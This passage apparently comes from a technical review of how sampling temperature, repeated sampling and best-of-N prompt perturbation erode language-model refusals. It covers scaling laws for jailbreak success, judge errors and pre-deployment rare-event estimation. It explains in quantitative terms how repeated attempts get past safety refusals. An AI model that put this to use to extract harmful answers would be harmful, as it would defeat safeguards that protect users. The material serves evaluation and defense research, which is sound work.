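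Another of their experiments suggests that a few words can produce much of the narrowing. The base version of Llama 3 70B wrote replies, and a small aligned model supplied a word whenever the base model was unsure. Most of these insertions came early, and the branching factor dropped quickly afterwards. The base model's continuations of typical assistant openings were evidently already narrow, so alignment may work partly by making those openings more probable, which is a form of branching.

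That account is probably incomplete, because the narrowing also depends on the training recipe. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, fine-tuning on example replies reduced the branching factor by 42%, and later training on preferences reduced it by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, preference training had the larger effect, reducing it by 26%, compared with 15% for fine-tuning.

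### Reward against log-probability

Sampling settings can also change how well an aligned model's replies score on the reward it was trained for. Tan and colleagues derive a trade-off from the exponential tilt that is optimal for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In logarithms, the tilt adds reward/β, minus a constant, to each reply's log-probability. Over a large sample of the aligned model's replies, the average log-probability is close to minus the entropy, which is a fixed number. It follows that

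average log-probability in the original model + average reward/β ≈ constant.

With β = 0.1, a sample whose average reward is 0.1 higher must have an average log-probability about one nat lower.

They tested this on their Llama 2 model with 1,000 prompts and 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature, from T = 0.5 to T = 1.5. Across resampled collections of replies, average reward and average log-probability had a correlation of −0.93. Higher temperatures gave lower log-probabilities and higher rewards. Among individual replies, the rank correlation was +0.38, so replies to which the original model assigned a higher probability tended to earn higher rewards. The two results are compatible because the first compares averages between collections and the second compares single replies.

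However, the derivation does not explain the effect of temperature, because it assumes samples from the aligned model at T = 1, and the constant changes at any other temperature. A whole-reply temperature also divides the reward term by T. If the original model gave two replies equal probability and training made one 10 nats less probable than the other, the gap would shrink to 8 nats at T = 1.25. Raising the temperature therefore weakens the influence of the reward, and the formula does not guarantee that the average reward will rise.

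The measured increase may therefore be specific to this model and reward. The log-probabilities were totals for whole replies, not averages per token, so reply length is one possible cause. If higher temperatures produced longer replies and the reward model preferred those, the same negative correlation would appear.

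## Refusals measured at different temperatures

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that changing the decoding settings made safety-trained open models answer harmful requests, without further training. For the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, they counted 89% of requests as answered, compared with 31% for a well-known jailbreak. Such a large effect is surprising if an early token decides whether the model refuses, because temperature only divides the log-odds at that token by T. Later experiments suggest that much of the effect came from the number of replies Huang's team drew for each request.

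### One reply or 392

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the 89% and the 31% measure different things. Huang and colleagues drew eight replies at each of 49 decoding settings, or 392 replies per request. One model picked the reply that looked most harmful, and a similar model then judged it. For the jailbreak, they drew one reply per request. If each reply to a request had a 1% chance of being harmful, a set of 392 replies would contain at least one harmful reply 98% of the time.

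The one-shot rate is the share of requests that get a harmful answer in a single reply, and the best-of-K rate is the share that get at least one in K replies. To find out which rate the settings affect, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests. They drew 49 replies with each of the 49 settings of temperature, top-k and top-p, and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.

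For the 13-billion-parameter model, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% across settings except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose with temperature and with looser top-k and top-p cutoffs. The steady one-shot rate partly contradicts Huang and colleagues, who described certain settings as making a single reply more likely to be harmful. However, the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, so the result does not hold equally well even within the same model family.

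### Why the average can stay the same

Imagine two sets of 100 harmful requests. In the first set, 20 requests always get a harmful answer and the other 80 never do. In the second set, every request gets a harmful answer a fifth of the time. Both sets have a one-shot rate of 20%. With 49 replies per request, the first set's rate is still 20%, because each request gets the same outcome every time. In the second set, the chance that a request gets 49 refusals in a row is 0.8⁴⁹, or about one in 56,000, so the best-of-49 rate is nearly 100%.

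Raising the temperature spread Llama 2's harmful answers across more requests. Chouldechova and colleagues estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each request and found that, at higher temperatures, it fell for many requests but rose from practically zero to slightly more for a larger number. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but the requests that rose from practically zero increased the best-of-49 rate.

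Dividing log-odds by T can produce this pattern. Suppose the first token is a choice between refusing and complying. At T = 1, the model complies 1% of the time with 80 of the requests and 99% of the time with the other 20.

| Temperature | Compliance, 80 requests | Compliance, 20 requests | One-shot rate | Best-of-49 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 20.0% | 20.4% |
| 1 | 1% | 99% | 20.6% | 51% |
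| 2 | 9% | 91% | 25.5% | 99% |

Higher temperatures raise low compliance rates and reduce high ones. The one-shot rate barely changes between T = 0.5 and T = 1 and rises by about five percentage points at T = 2. Over the same range, the best-of-49 rate rises from about a fifth of requests to nearly all of them. Real refusals involve more than one choice between two tokens, so the example can reproduce only the general pattern of the measurements.

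### Newer models at a temperature of 2

Models newer than Llama 2 behave similarly. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models, including the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8. They identified the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten replies to each prompt at T = 2, cutting off unlikely tokens to keep the text coherent.

On average, 91.9% of the replies to these prompts were still coherent refusals, but between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal. If every reply had the same 8.1% chance of not being a coherent refusal, 57% of prompts would get at least one such reply in ten. The observed shares are lower, which suggests that some prompts are much more likely to fail than others. This comparison is rough, because the 8.1% includes incoherent replies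 and the observed shares do not.

Newer, larger models did not have more stable refusals in this study. Qwen3.8, the largest of the seven models, kept only 84.0% of its refusals on one of the three test sets, the lowest result for any model. A lost refusal can be an improvement, though, because the test sets included harmless prompts, which a model should answer.

Howard and colleagues also found that, under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B started 87 of its 91 refusals of harmful requests in one test set with the same few words. At T = 2, 43% of its replies to refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any refusal opening on the researchers' list. Yet about 93% of its replies to refused prompts in that test set were still refusals. The model must often have refused after an unusual start, so the first few words do not always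 decide the outcome.

A simple classifier could also predict almost perfectly whether a model would refuse, using only the model's activations at the end of the prompt. So in many cases, the prompt seems to have largely determined whether the model would refuse before it wrote anything. This would help explain why most refusals persist even at a temperature of 2.

The researchers built a defense based on the regularity of refusals. The model first writes a reply greedily, and the software returns it if it begins like a refusal. Otherwise, the software discards it and samples a new reply at the higher temperature. This raised the average share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%.

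### How often the label changes

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much the result of a refusal test depends on which reply is sampled. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed initializes the random number generator, so a new seed gives a new sample. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label across the 20 replies.

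The next table counts the requests whose label changed between seeds at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

The average over the four models rose from 7.8% at T = 0 to 19.4% at T = 1, with about half of the increase occurring by T = 0.3. Full compliance, however, was least common at T = 1, at 3.0% of replies. Larsen suggests that this may reflect less coherent text at that temperature rather than stronger safeguards. The models may also have become less consistent on requests they usually answered, as with the 20 requests in the invented example.

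Many of the label changes involved only partial compliance. On average, 24.9% of requests got more than one of the three labels, but only 11.4% got full compliance on some replies but not others. Labels also changed most often on requests where the harm of answering is debatable. For nearly nine in ten requests about copyrighted text, the most frequent label appeared on fewer than 16 of the 20 replies. The same was true of about a fifth of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm.

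Other tests contain ambiguous requests too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from an earlier jailbreak study and concluded that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. When a model answers such requests only some of the time, the inconsistency may reflect uncertainty about the rule, which is a different problem from occasionally breaking a rule the model usually follows.

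Labels changed even at T = 0, where a model should give the same reply every time. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 18%. Small rounding differences in the hardware's calculations probably caused the variation. Commercial models also vary. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) repeatedly asked two Claude models harmless questions at T = 0. The replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

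Some of the variation came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Larsen ran it at its default temperature of 1, and it sometimes gave identical replies different labels. This accounts for at least 9 of the 81 requests whose labels changed for Qwen 2.5 at T = 0. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with Haiku on 89.1% of the replies that both labeled. When Larsen kept only the replies on which the judges agreed, the share of requests with changing labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Judge error may not explain the whole drop, because judges also tend to disagree about replies that are borderline.

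### How many replies are enough

Larsen also used Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama judge to estimate how many replies an evaluator needs per request. For each temperature, the table gives how often the label from one reply, or the most common label among three, matched the most common label among all five.

| Temperature | One reply | Most common label among three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
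| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

One reply was enough for agreement above 97% at T = 0, and three were enough at T = 0.3. Three were not enough at the two higher temperatures, where Larsen recommends using all five. But the label is based on those same five replies, so they always agree with it, and the data cannot show whether five would be enough to match a larger sample. Three of the five are also more likely to match the label than three new replies would be, because they helped determine it.

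The most common label also hides rare failures. If a model gives a harmful answer to some request 5% of the time, the most common label among five replies will be "refusal" about 99.9% of the time. A single reply would agree with that label about 95% of the time, and the evaluator would record the request as safe. These sample counts are useful for learning what a model usually does with a request, but far too low for measuring how often it does something else.

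### When temperature changes the one-shot rate

In some tests, temperature does affect the one-shot rate. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested three existing jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B. With one of them, harmful answers rose from 1 of 50 requests (2%) at T = 0 to 10 of 50 (20%) at T = 1, an increase that chance alone would rarely produce. They report no comparable rise for the other two.

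In the same study, changing the system prompt had a larger effect than changing the temperature. With the same jailbreak at T = 0, adding an ordinary description of a conscientious personality to the system prompt raised the rate from 2% to 58%.

Monteuuis and colleagues found no consistent effect of temperature on the one-shot success rate. They collected prompts from four jailbreaks that had already worked on a model, then sampled new replies at different temperatures. The models had 1 to 70 billion parameters. Raising the temperature from T = 0 to T = 1 changed the success rate by at most 18 percentage points, increasing it in some cases and decreasing it in others. The paper also includes a hypothetical example of a jailbreak that succeeds 10% of the time at T = 0 and 40% at T = 1.

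The data from Monteuuis and colleagues don't support their conclusion that evaluators need not report the temperature of the model they test. They describe an evaluation set of only ten prompts, so with five runs of each, a change of 18 percentage points would be nine runs out of 50. A change of that size could matter a great deal for a model with a low failure rate.

These studies may disagree because the effect of temperature depends on how likely a harmful answer already was. Suppose a jailbreak gives every request a 20% chance of a harmful answer at T = 1, and the opening token decides the outcome. Greedy decoding (T = 0) then produces only refusals, so raising the temperature to 1 increases the rate of harmful answers from zero to 20%. If the chance at T = 1 is 80% instead, greedy decoding always produces the harmful answer, and raising the temperature to 1 lowers the rate from 100%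 to 80%. For an ordinary harmful request with a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer at T = 1, the rate is practically zero at both temperatures.

Temperature would therefore matter most for requests where the model is almost equally likely to comply or refuse, and the direction of the effect would depend on which response is more likely. The jailbreak that went from 2% to 20% may have brought many requests close to that point while leaving refusal more likely. Prompts that have already worked once, like those of Monteuuis and colleagues, probably include many for which compliance is more likely, so their compliance rates have more room to fall. Howard and colleagues started from prompts that the models refused under greedy decoding, so their measure could only stay the same or fall.

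For the jailbreak that responded to temperature, Park and colleagues found that success rates under different system prompts were far apart at T = 0 and moved closer together as the temperature rose. This fits the explanation that sampling lowers high rates and raises low ones. With another jailbreak, however, the rates were nearly equal at T = 0 and moved apart at higher temperatures. This could still happen if the system prompts had changed the underlying probabilities without changing which opening was most likely, but the published rates are not enough to confirm that. A direct test would compare the probabilities of refusing and complying openings for each request before changing the temperature.

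### Incoherent text counted as harmful

Judges can mistake gibberish for compliance, so the measured rate can rise without the model giving more harmful answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2 7B, drew 100 replies to each at T = 0.8, and assessed the results in four ways.

| Method of assessment | Requests with at least one success in 100 replies |
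|---|---|
| Reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals | 100% |
| Classifier from Huang and colleagues | 80% |
| Qwen3 judge that scores how specific and convincing the answer is | 50% |
| Reading by one of the researchers | about 42% |

When the researchers drew only one reply per request, all three automated methods gave a rate of zero. Some of the apparent successes among the 100 replies were incoherent text that contained words from the request and passed the first test because it had no refusal phrase. Nguyen and colleagues leave open how much of the increase comes from real harmful answers rather than incoherent text that the judges wrongly counted as harmful. The Qwen3 judge and the manual reading gave similar results, which suggests that many of the successes were real, though Nguyen and colleagues describe the manual reading as informal.

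These results also make the rise in Chouldechova and colleagues' best-of-49 rate harder to interpret. Chouldechova and colleagues used the classifiers that Huang and colleagues had released, and assumed a perfect judge for that part of their analysis. Huang and colleagues already knew that their classifier had labeled some replies containing only special symbols as harmful, and they removed such replies from their results.

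Even a small error rate in the judge matters when an evaluator draws many replies per request. If the judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless replies as harmful, the measured rate of harmful answers from a single reply rises by at most one percentage point. With 49 replies per request, 39% of requests would appear to get a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. Higher temperatures would make this worse if they produced more of the incoherent text that the judge mislabels.

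The one-shot rate can change for the same reason. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

(share of harmful replies detected) × (true rate) + (share of other replies wrongly flagged) × (1 − true rate).

Suppose a model gives harmful replies 2% of the time at every temperature, and the judge detects 90% of them. If the judge also wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies at a low temperature and 10% at a high one, the measured rate rises from 2.8% to 11.6%, although the true rate is unchanged.

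Incoherent text can also lower the measured rate. Larsen's judge had to label every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, with no separate label for gibberish. If the judge labeled most gibberish as refusal, the models would seem safer at higher temperatures. The same text could therefore count as a success in one study and a refusal in another.

Judges add further noise if they sample their verdicts. Monteuuis and colleagues tested a rule that counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts in a row. For one jailbreak, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the success rate from 86% to 32%. Changing the tested model's temperature never had an effect that large in their experiments.

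Judge error is unlikely to explain all of the increases. Park and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the highest of ten ratings. In a comparison with human labels on 100 replies, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones. It would have had to make this error about four times as often on replies sampled at T = 1 to produce the entire rise from 2% to 20%. Howard and colleagues checked separately for incoherent text and still found coherent replies that were not refusals at T = 2, but they did not report how many of those were harmful.

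## Repeated attempts at a refused request

A model that gives a harmful answer to a request with probability p = 1/10,000 (the elicitation probability) will typically refuse, but 50,000 independent replies have a more than 99% chance of including at least one harmful answer. The chance of K refusals in a row is (1 − p)^K, which is close to e^(−pK) for small p. If −ln p is treated as a barrier measured in nats, each additional nat multiplies the number of attempts needed for a given chance of success by about 2.72.

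In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues repeatedly sent models 159 harmful requests, altering each one slightly and at random before every attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in the original wording. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 78% of them. When the researchers sent successful versions again, only about 30% of the replies were harmful on average across models, so even for those versions a harmful answer was usually not the most likely outcome.

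### Why averages look like power laws

Suppose half of all requests have a 10% chance of a harmful answer on each attempt, a quarter have a 1% chance, an eighth have a 0.1% chance, and so on. The table shows the share of requests the model has refused every time.

| Attempts | Requests with a 10% chance | Requests with a 1% chance | Requests with a 0.1% chance | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
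| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 33% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 37% | 16% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 8% |

Among requests with the same chance of being answered on each attempt, the share still refused falls exponentially with the number of attempts, K. Across all requests, the share follows a power law proportional to K^(−0.3), so it only halves with every tenfold increase in attempts. After K attempts, most of the requests still refused have a chance below about 1/K of being answered on each attempt, so the overall share depends on how many such requests there are.

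Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), the share still refused after K attempts eventually falls as K^(−b). Under mild conditions, a power law in the average also implies a density of this form. In the data from Hughes and colleagues, Schaeffer's team found exponential decay for individual requests and a power law for the average in most models. Llama 3 8B was an exception, with refusals that disappeared faster than any power law. It had answered every request at least once within the permitted attempts, so the data contained no extremely hard requests to slow the average decline.

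The number of attempts needed to get a model to comply seems to depend partly on the request itself. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by this number, and the correlations between different models' rankings were typically 0.6 to 0.8.

### Forecasts from a fixed exponent

Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the negative logarithm of the best-of-K rate. When few requests are still refused, this logarithm is close to the share refused. Using the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The predictions were consistently too low for models that ended with high rates.

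With fewer samples, such fits can be very inaccurate. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that ordinary regression assumes independent points with equal variance, but the rates at different values of K come from the same replies and have different variances. A power law may also hold only at values of K larger than those in the data. In their tests, straight-line fits often predicted success rates above 100%. They recommend fitting the distribution of difficulty directly and taking more samples from the hardest prompts.

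Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, also start from the distribution of difficulty. They assume that the chance of a harmful answer varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family for numbers between 0 and 1. As *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had shown, this produces a power law when K is large. If b is the Beta parameter that governs the hardest requests,

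share refused after K attempts ≈ share refused after n attempts × (n/K)^b.

If b = 0.3 and 40% of requests are still refused after 100 attempts, the formula predicts that 20% will still be refused after 1,000. Across 12 combinations of jailbreak, model and judge, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts to predict the rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Using each request's observed rate directly gave an error of 12.04 points, because a request with no harmful answer in 100 attempts is then predicted never to get one. They also found that a jailbreak with a lower success rate on the first attempt could overtake another within 15 attempts, so a ranking based on single replies may not hold for repeated ones.

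Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, add an exponential term:

share refused after K attempts ≈ C × K^(−ν) × e^(−μK).

The term appears if even the safest request has some minimum chance of a harmful answer. Jailbreak prompts produced this faster decay in a small Llama model, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law.

### Two barriers

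Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent is not fixed at all. In this model, each attempt uses a new, slightly altered version of the request, and the probability that one reply to that version is harmful is

p = e^(−α − η/T), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

The fixed barrier α depends only on the request, not on temperature. The thermal barrier η differs between versions of the same request, and its effect is proportional to 1/T. Across requests, α follows a normal distribution. Across versions of one request, η follows an exponential distribution, and the logarithm of its rate is normally distributed across requests. Five numbers therefore describe a language model: the mean and spread of α, the mean and spread of the log-rate, and the correlation between α and the log-rate.

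Biroli takes the formula from physics, where the rate of crossing an energy barrier falls exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the temperature. He does not derive it from token probabilities, but choices between tokens can produce both kinds of barrier. If a harmful reply requires one particular token out of seven equally likely ones, its chance is one in seven at any temperature, which is a fixed barrier of 1.9 nats. If it requires a token whose log-probability is 7 nats below that of the only alternative, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduces the gap to 4.7 nats.

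At T = 1, the total barrier −ln p(1) equals α + η. Subtracting α and dividing the remainder by the new temperature T′ gives

p(T′) = e^(−α(1 − 1/T′)) × p(1)^(1/T′).

Suppose p is one in 10,000 at T = 1, a total barrier of 9.2 nats, of which 2 are fixed. At T = 1.5, the barrier is 2 + 7.2/1.5 = 6.8 nats.

| Temperature | Fixed barrier of 2 nats | Whole barrier scales with 1/T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 100 million |
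| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 460 |

The fixed part reduces the effect of temperature in both directions.

The formula must fail near T = 0, where it gives an almost zero probability of a harmful answer for any version with a thermal barrier, even one whose most probable tokens lead to such an answer. When Hughes and colleagues repeated their experiment at T = 0, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer fell by only 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

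The barrier model also does not specify the token at which the crossing happens, so it cannot be used to distinguish accumulation from branching. In one of Biroli's experiments, the language model's activations at the end of the altered request accounted for 69% of the variation in the log-probability of a harmful reply between versions of the same request. The wording had therefore determined much of the difference before the language model wrote its first token.

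### An exponent that drifts

Averaging p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, over all versions of a request gives a combined barrier E = −ln(average p), which roughly follows a normal distribution across requests. After K attempts, the requests still refused are mostly those with E above ln K. Because the upper tail of a normal distribution thins quickly, the share still refused falls faster than a power law in K, and each tenfold increase in attempts removes a larger fraction of the remaining requests than the last. When K is very large, the local power-law exponent grows roughly as ln K divided by the variance of E.

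Biroli measured this drift in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a strict judge called the HarmBench classifier.

| Attempts | Measured exponent | Exponent predicted by the barrier model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Ten times as many attempts would leave 58% of the refused requests still refused if the exponent stayed at 0.24, but only 22% if it were 0.65. A power law fitted to early attempts therefore makes a model look safer than it is when requests are repeated many times.

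### Tests on open models

Biroli fitted the barrier model to five open models from 2024 with three to nine billion weights: three Qwen2.5 models (one a base model), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Once rescaled by the fitted numbers, the models' success curves followed the predicted family. For two of the Qwen models, Biroli also extrapolated from 100 altered versions per request to 10,000 attempts on 400 requests. The next table shows the typical factor by which each law's prediction of the share of requests still refused was off. It gives results using labels from Granite Guardian, which is a more lenient judge, using labels from the HarmBench classifier, and requiring both to agree.

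| Model and labels | Barrier model | Beta law | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, Granite | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, both | 1.05 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Granite | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, both | 1.05 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The barrier model was the most accurate in every row. It was also more accurate than the Beta law on requests that Biroli had left out of the fit. However, the fit used 30,000 replies per request (300 to each of the 100 versions) to predict the outcome of 10,000 single replies. The result is good evidence for the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that an evaluator could get the same accuracy from 100 replies. Feng and colleagues used only 100 attempts per request, but they extrapolated only to 1,000.

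The evidence for the temperature formula is narrower because it comes from only one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Biroli collected the model's replies to 100 requests at T = 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5, and predicted the results from data at T = 1. Keeping α fixed made the error 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than it was under the simple alternative of letting the whole barrier scale with 1/T.

### What the judges counted as harmful

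The study's main weakness is its labels. Biroli read 500 replies from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model without seeing the judges' verdicts, and counted a reply as harmful if it gave even part of the requested content. By this standard, only 14% of the replies that Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench and 88% for replies that both flagged. However, HarmBench caught only 30% of the harmful replies that at least one judge flagged, while Granite caught 85%.

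Both judges may also have missed most of the harmful replies. Biroli checked 96 replies that neither judge had flagged and found 3 harmful ones. Unflagged replies make up about 3.8 million of the 4 million in the experiment, so a rate of 3% would mean roughly 119,000 missed harmful replies, about four times as many as the judges caught together. The estimate is rough because it depends on three replies, but even the low end of its confidence interval exceeds the number caught.

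The fitted barriers are therefore a poor measure of how often a person would find these models' replies harmful. For the same replies from the 3-billion-parameter model, the average combined barrier was 3.1 nats with Granite's labels and 6.5 with HarmBench's, a factor of about 30 in probability. The case against a fixed exponent is more reliable. The drift and the accurate extrapolation also appeared with HarmBench's stricter labels, so they do not depend on Granite's errors.

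The temperature formula has less support. Biroli lists the HarmBench classifier only for the two largest experiments, which did not include the temperature tests or the other three models. In a smaller experiment that changed the thermal barrier at three temperatures, Granite's labels showed the expected weakening at higher temperatures, while HarmBench's showed no clear trend. The formula may describe when Granite flags a reply better than it describes when a reply is harmful.

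### The exponential term

Judge error also complicates the disagreement with Halder and colleagues. Biroli attributes their exponential term to the limited number of requests in a test set. Once only the hardest request remains, the average must fall exponentially, as it does for any single request. In Biroli's data, smaller random subsets of requests reached this stage earlier, as the explanation predicts. But Biroli did not test Halder and colleagues' jailbreak prompts, which may still give even the safest requests a minimum chance of a harmful answer.

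Judge error can create such a minimum. On the 20 hardest requests, Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of replies. At that rate, almost any request would appear to have received a harmful answer within 500 attempts. Halder and colleagues used Mistral-7B as their judge, and a constant error rate would produce exactly their exponential term. But they saw no such term without jailbreak prompts, so judge error could fully explain their results only if the judge made more errors on replies to those prompts.

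### Implications for defenders

Defenders using Biroli's model need both the mean and the spread of the combined barrier to predict how a language model holds up under repeated attempts. Suppose two language models both have a mean barrier of 7 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first and 2 in the second. If a request gets a harmful answer once ln K exceeds its barrier, ten attempts succeed on almost none of the first model's requests and about 1% of the second's. After 10,000 attempts, the figures are nearly 100% and 87%.

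Biroli concludes that a wide spread can protect better against heavy repetition, although it leaves some requests that need few attempts. This calculation weights every request equally, so a defender would also need to know how dangerous the easy ones are.

Models also seem to differ in the kind of barrier they have. By Granite's labels, 2.7 of the 3.0 nats in Gemma's average combined barrier were fixed, compared with 0.5 of 2.8 in Llama's. Raising T from 1 to 1.5 should therefore weaken Llama's refusals more than Gemma's. For a request with median values, the formula implies that the average rate of harmful replies would rise by about 40% in Llama and 10% in Gemma, although Biroli did not test temperature on either model. Both increases are small because the versions of the request with the lowest thermal barriers contribute most to the average, and temperature affects those least. Lowering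 the temperature would therefore do little against repeated attempts with varied wording.

These laws all assume that attempts are independent. As Kazdan and colleagues note, this excludes methods that use earlier replies to choose the next prompt, so a defender cannot treat the predicted rates as an upper limit. The laws also do not imply that every request eventually gets a harmful answer in practice. When Biroli required both judges to agree, about a tenth of the 400 requests got no harmful reply in 10,000 attempts.

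## Estimating rare behaviors before deployment

A request that gets no harmful reply in 10,000 attempts may still get one later, because a run without failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If replies are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n replies is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence. The limit is 1% after 300 replies without a failure and 0.03% after 10,000.

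Much lower rates can matter once a model is in wide use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests to get the expected number of failures. If a service answers a billion requests a day, a failure that occurs once in a million replies will happen about 1,000 times a day. A developer who tested a million replies would have a 37% chance of missing it. Measuring its rate to within about 10% would take around 100 failures, and therefore around 100 million replies.

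Researchers have tried to avoid this problem either by making failures more common by a known amount and then correcting for the increase, or by extrapolating from requests that come close to causing a failure.

### Sampling from a tilted distribution

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and colleagues studied TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million weights that writes stories for young children. It is small enough for researchers to check rare-event estimates against millions of ordinary samples. Every story continued the same prompt for 100 tokens. The researchers scored the stories with the automated readability index, which rises with word and sentence length. A score of 1 suits a child of five or six and a score of 14 suits a university student, so high scores are unwanted for this model.

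They tilted the model's distribution exponentially, by a factor of e^(k × score). Sampling directly from the result is impractical, so they revised one story many times, much as Karan and Du did with their drafts:

1. Cut the story at a random position and keep the text before the cut.
2. Have the original model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new version if k × score has not fallen. Otherwise, accept it with probability e^(k × change in score).

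With k = 0.5, for example, the procedure accepts a new ending that lowers the score by 2 about 37% of the time. Acceptance depends only on the scores, because the original model writes the endings and its token probabilities cancel out. After enough revisions, the stories follow the tilted distribution, which favors high scores if k is positive and low scores if k is negative.

The researchers increased k in ten stages in each direction, with 40,000 revisions per stage, so that each stage started close to its target. They discarded the first tenth of the samples and any value of k for which parallel runs still disagreed.

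The last step uses the tilted samples to estimate rates for the original model. Tilting makes a story e^(k × score)/Z times as common as before, where Z is the rescaling constant. Suppose k = 1 and Z = e⁴. Stories with a score of 14 are then e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as common as in the original model. If they make up 10% of the tilted sample, their original rate is about one in 220,000.

In practice Z is unknown, but the probabilities in each tilted distribution must add up to one. This gives one equation for each value of k, and the researchers solved them together. The solution is reliable only if the samples from neighboring values of k overlap, because the overlap links one Z to the next.

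### What the tails contained

Dorman and colleagues generated about 8 million stories by revision and kept about 7 million. A revision rewrites only half a story on average, so this took about as many tokens as the 4.2 million complete stories they sampled directly for comparison. The direct sample had few or no stories with extreme scores, while the tilted samples covered these scores well and went beyond the range of the training data. According to the 2026 conference summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, the rarest stories had properties that the researchers expect once in a hundred trillion samples.

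Many of the stories with the highest scores repeated a fragment such as "ru" dozens of times. The index treats the resulting long "words" as difficult vocabulary, so these high scores did not reflect sophisticated prose. The model assigned these texts surprisingly high probabilities, probably because after several "ru"s, another is likely. If so, only the start of the repetition is improbable, which resembles branching more than a steady accumulation of small shifts. Dorman and colleagues suggest that a simple filter on repeated tokens could block such text. An evaluator could not have identified this kind of failure from the estimated rate alone.

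The researchers estimated the error by repeatedly drawing a random selection of their runs and recomputing the results. For extreme scores, the confidence intervals were much narrower, relative to the estimates, than those from direct sampling. However, some of the lowest rates differed between the full runs and the first half of each run by about as much as the rates themselves. These estimates are therefore probably correct to about an order of magnitude. Longer runs would improve them more than additional runs of the same length.

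The method would be harder to apply to refusals because it needs a score that changes gradually, which a label of "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't provide. The researchers suggest a substitute, such as a count of words associated with unsafe text, but it would have to track the real behavior closely.

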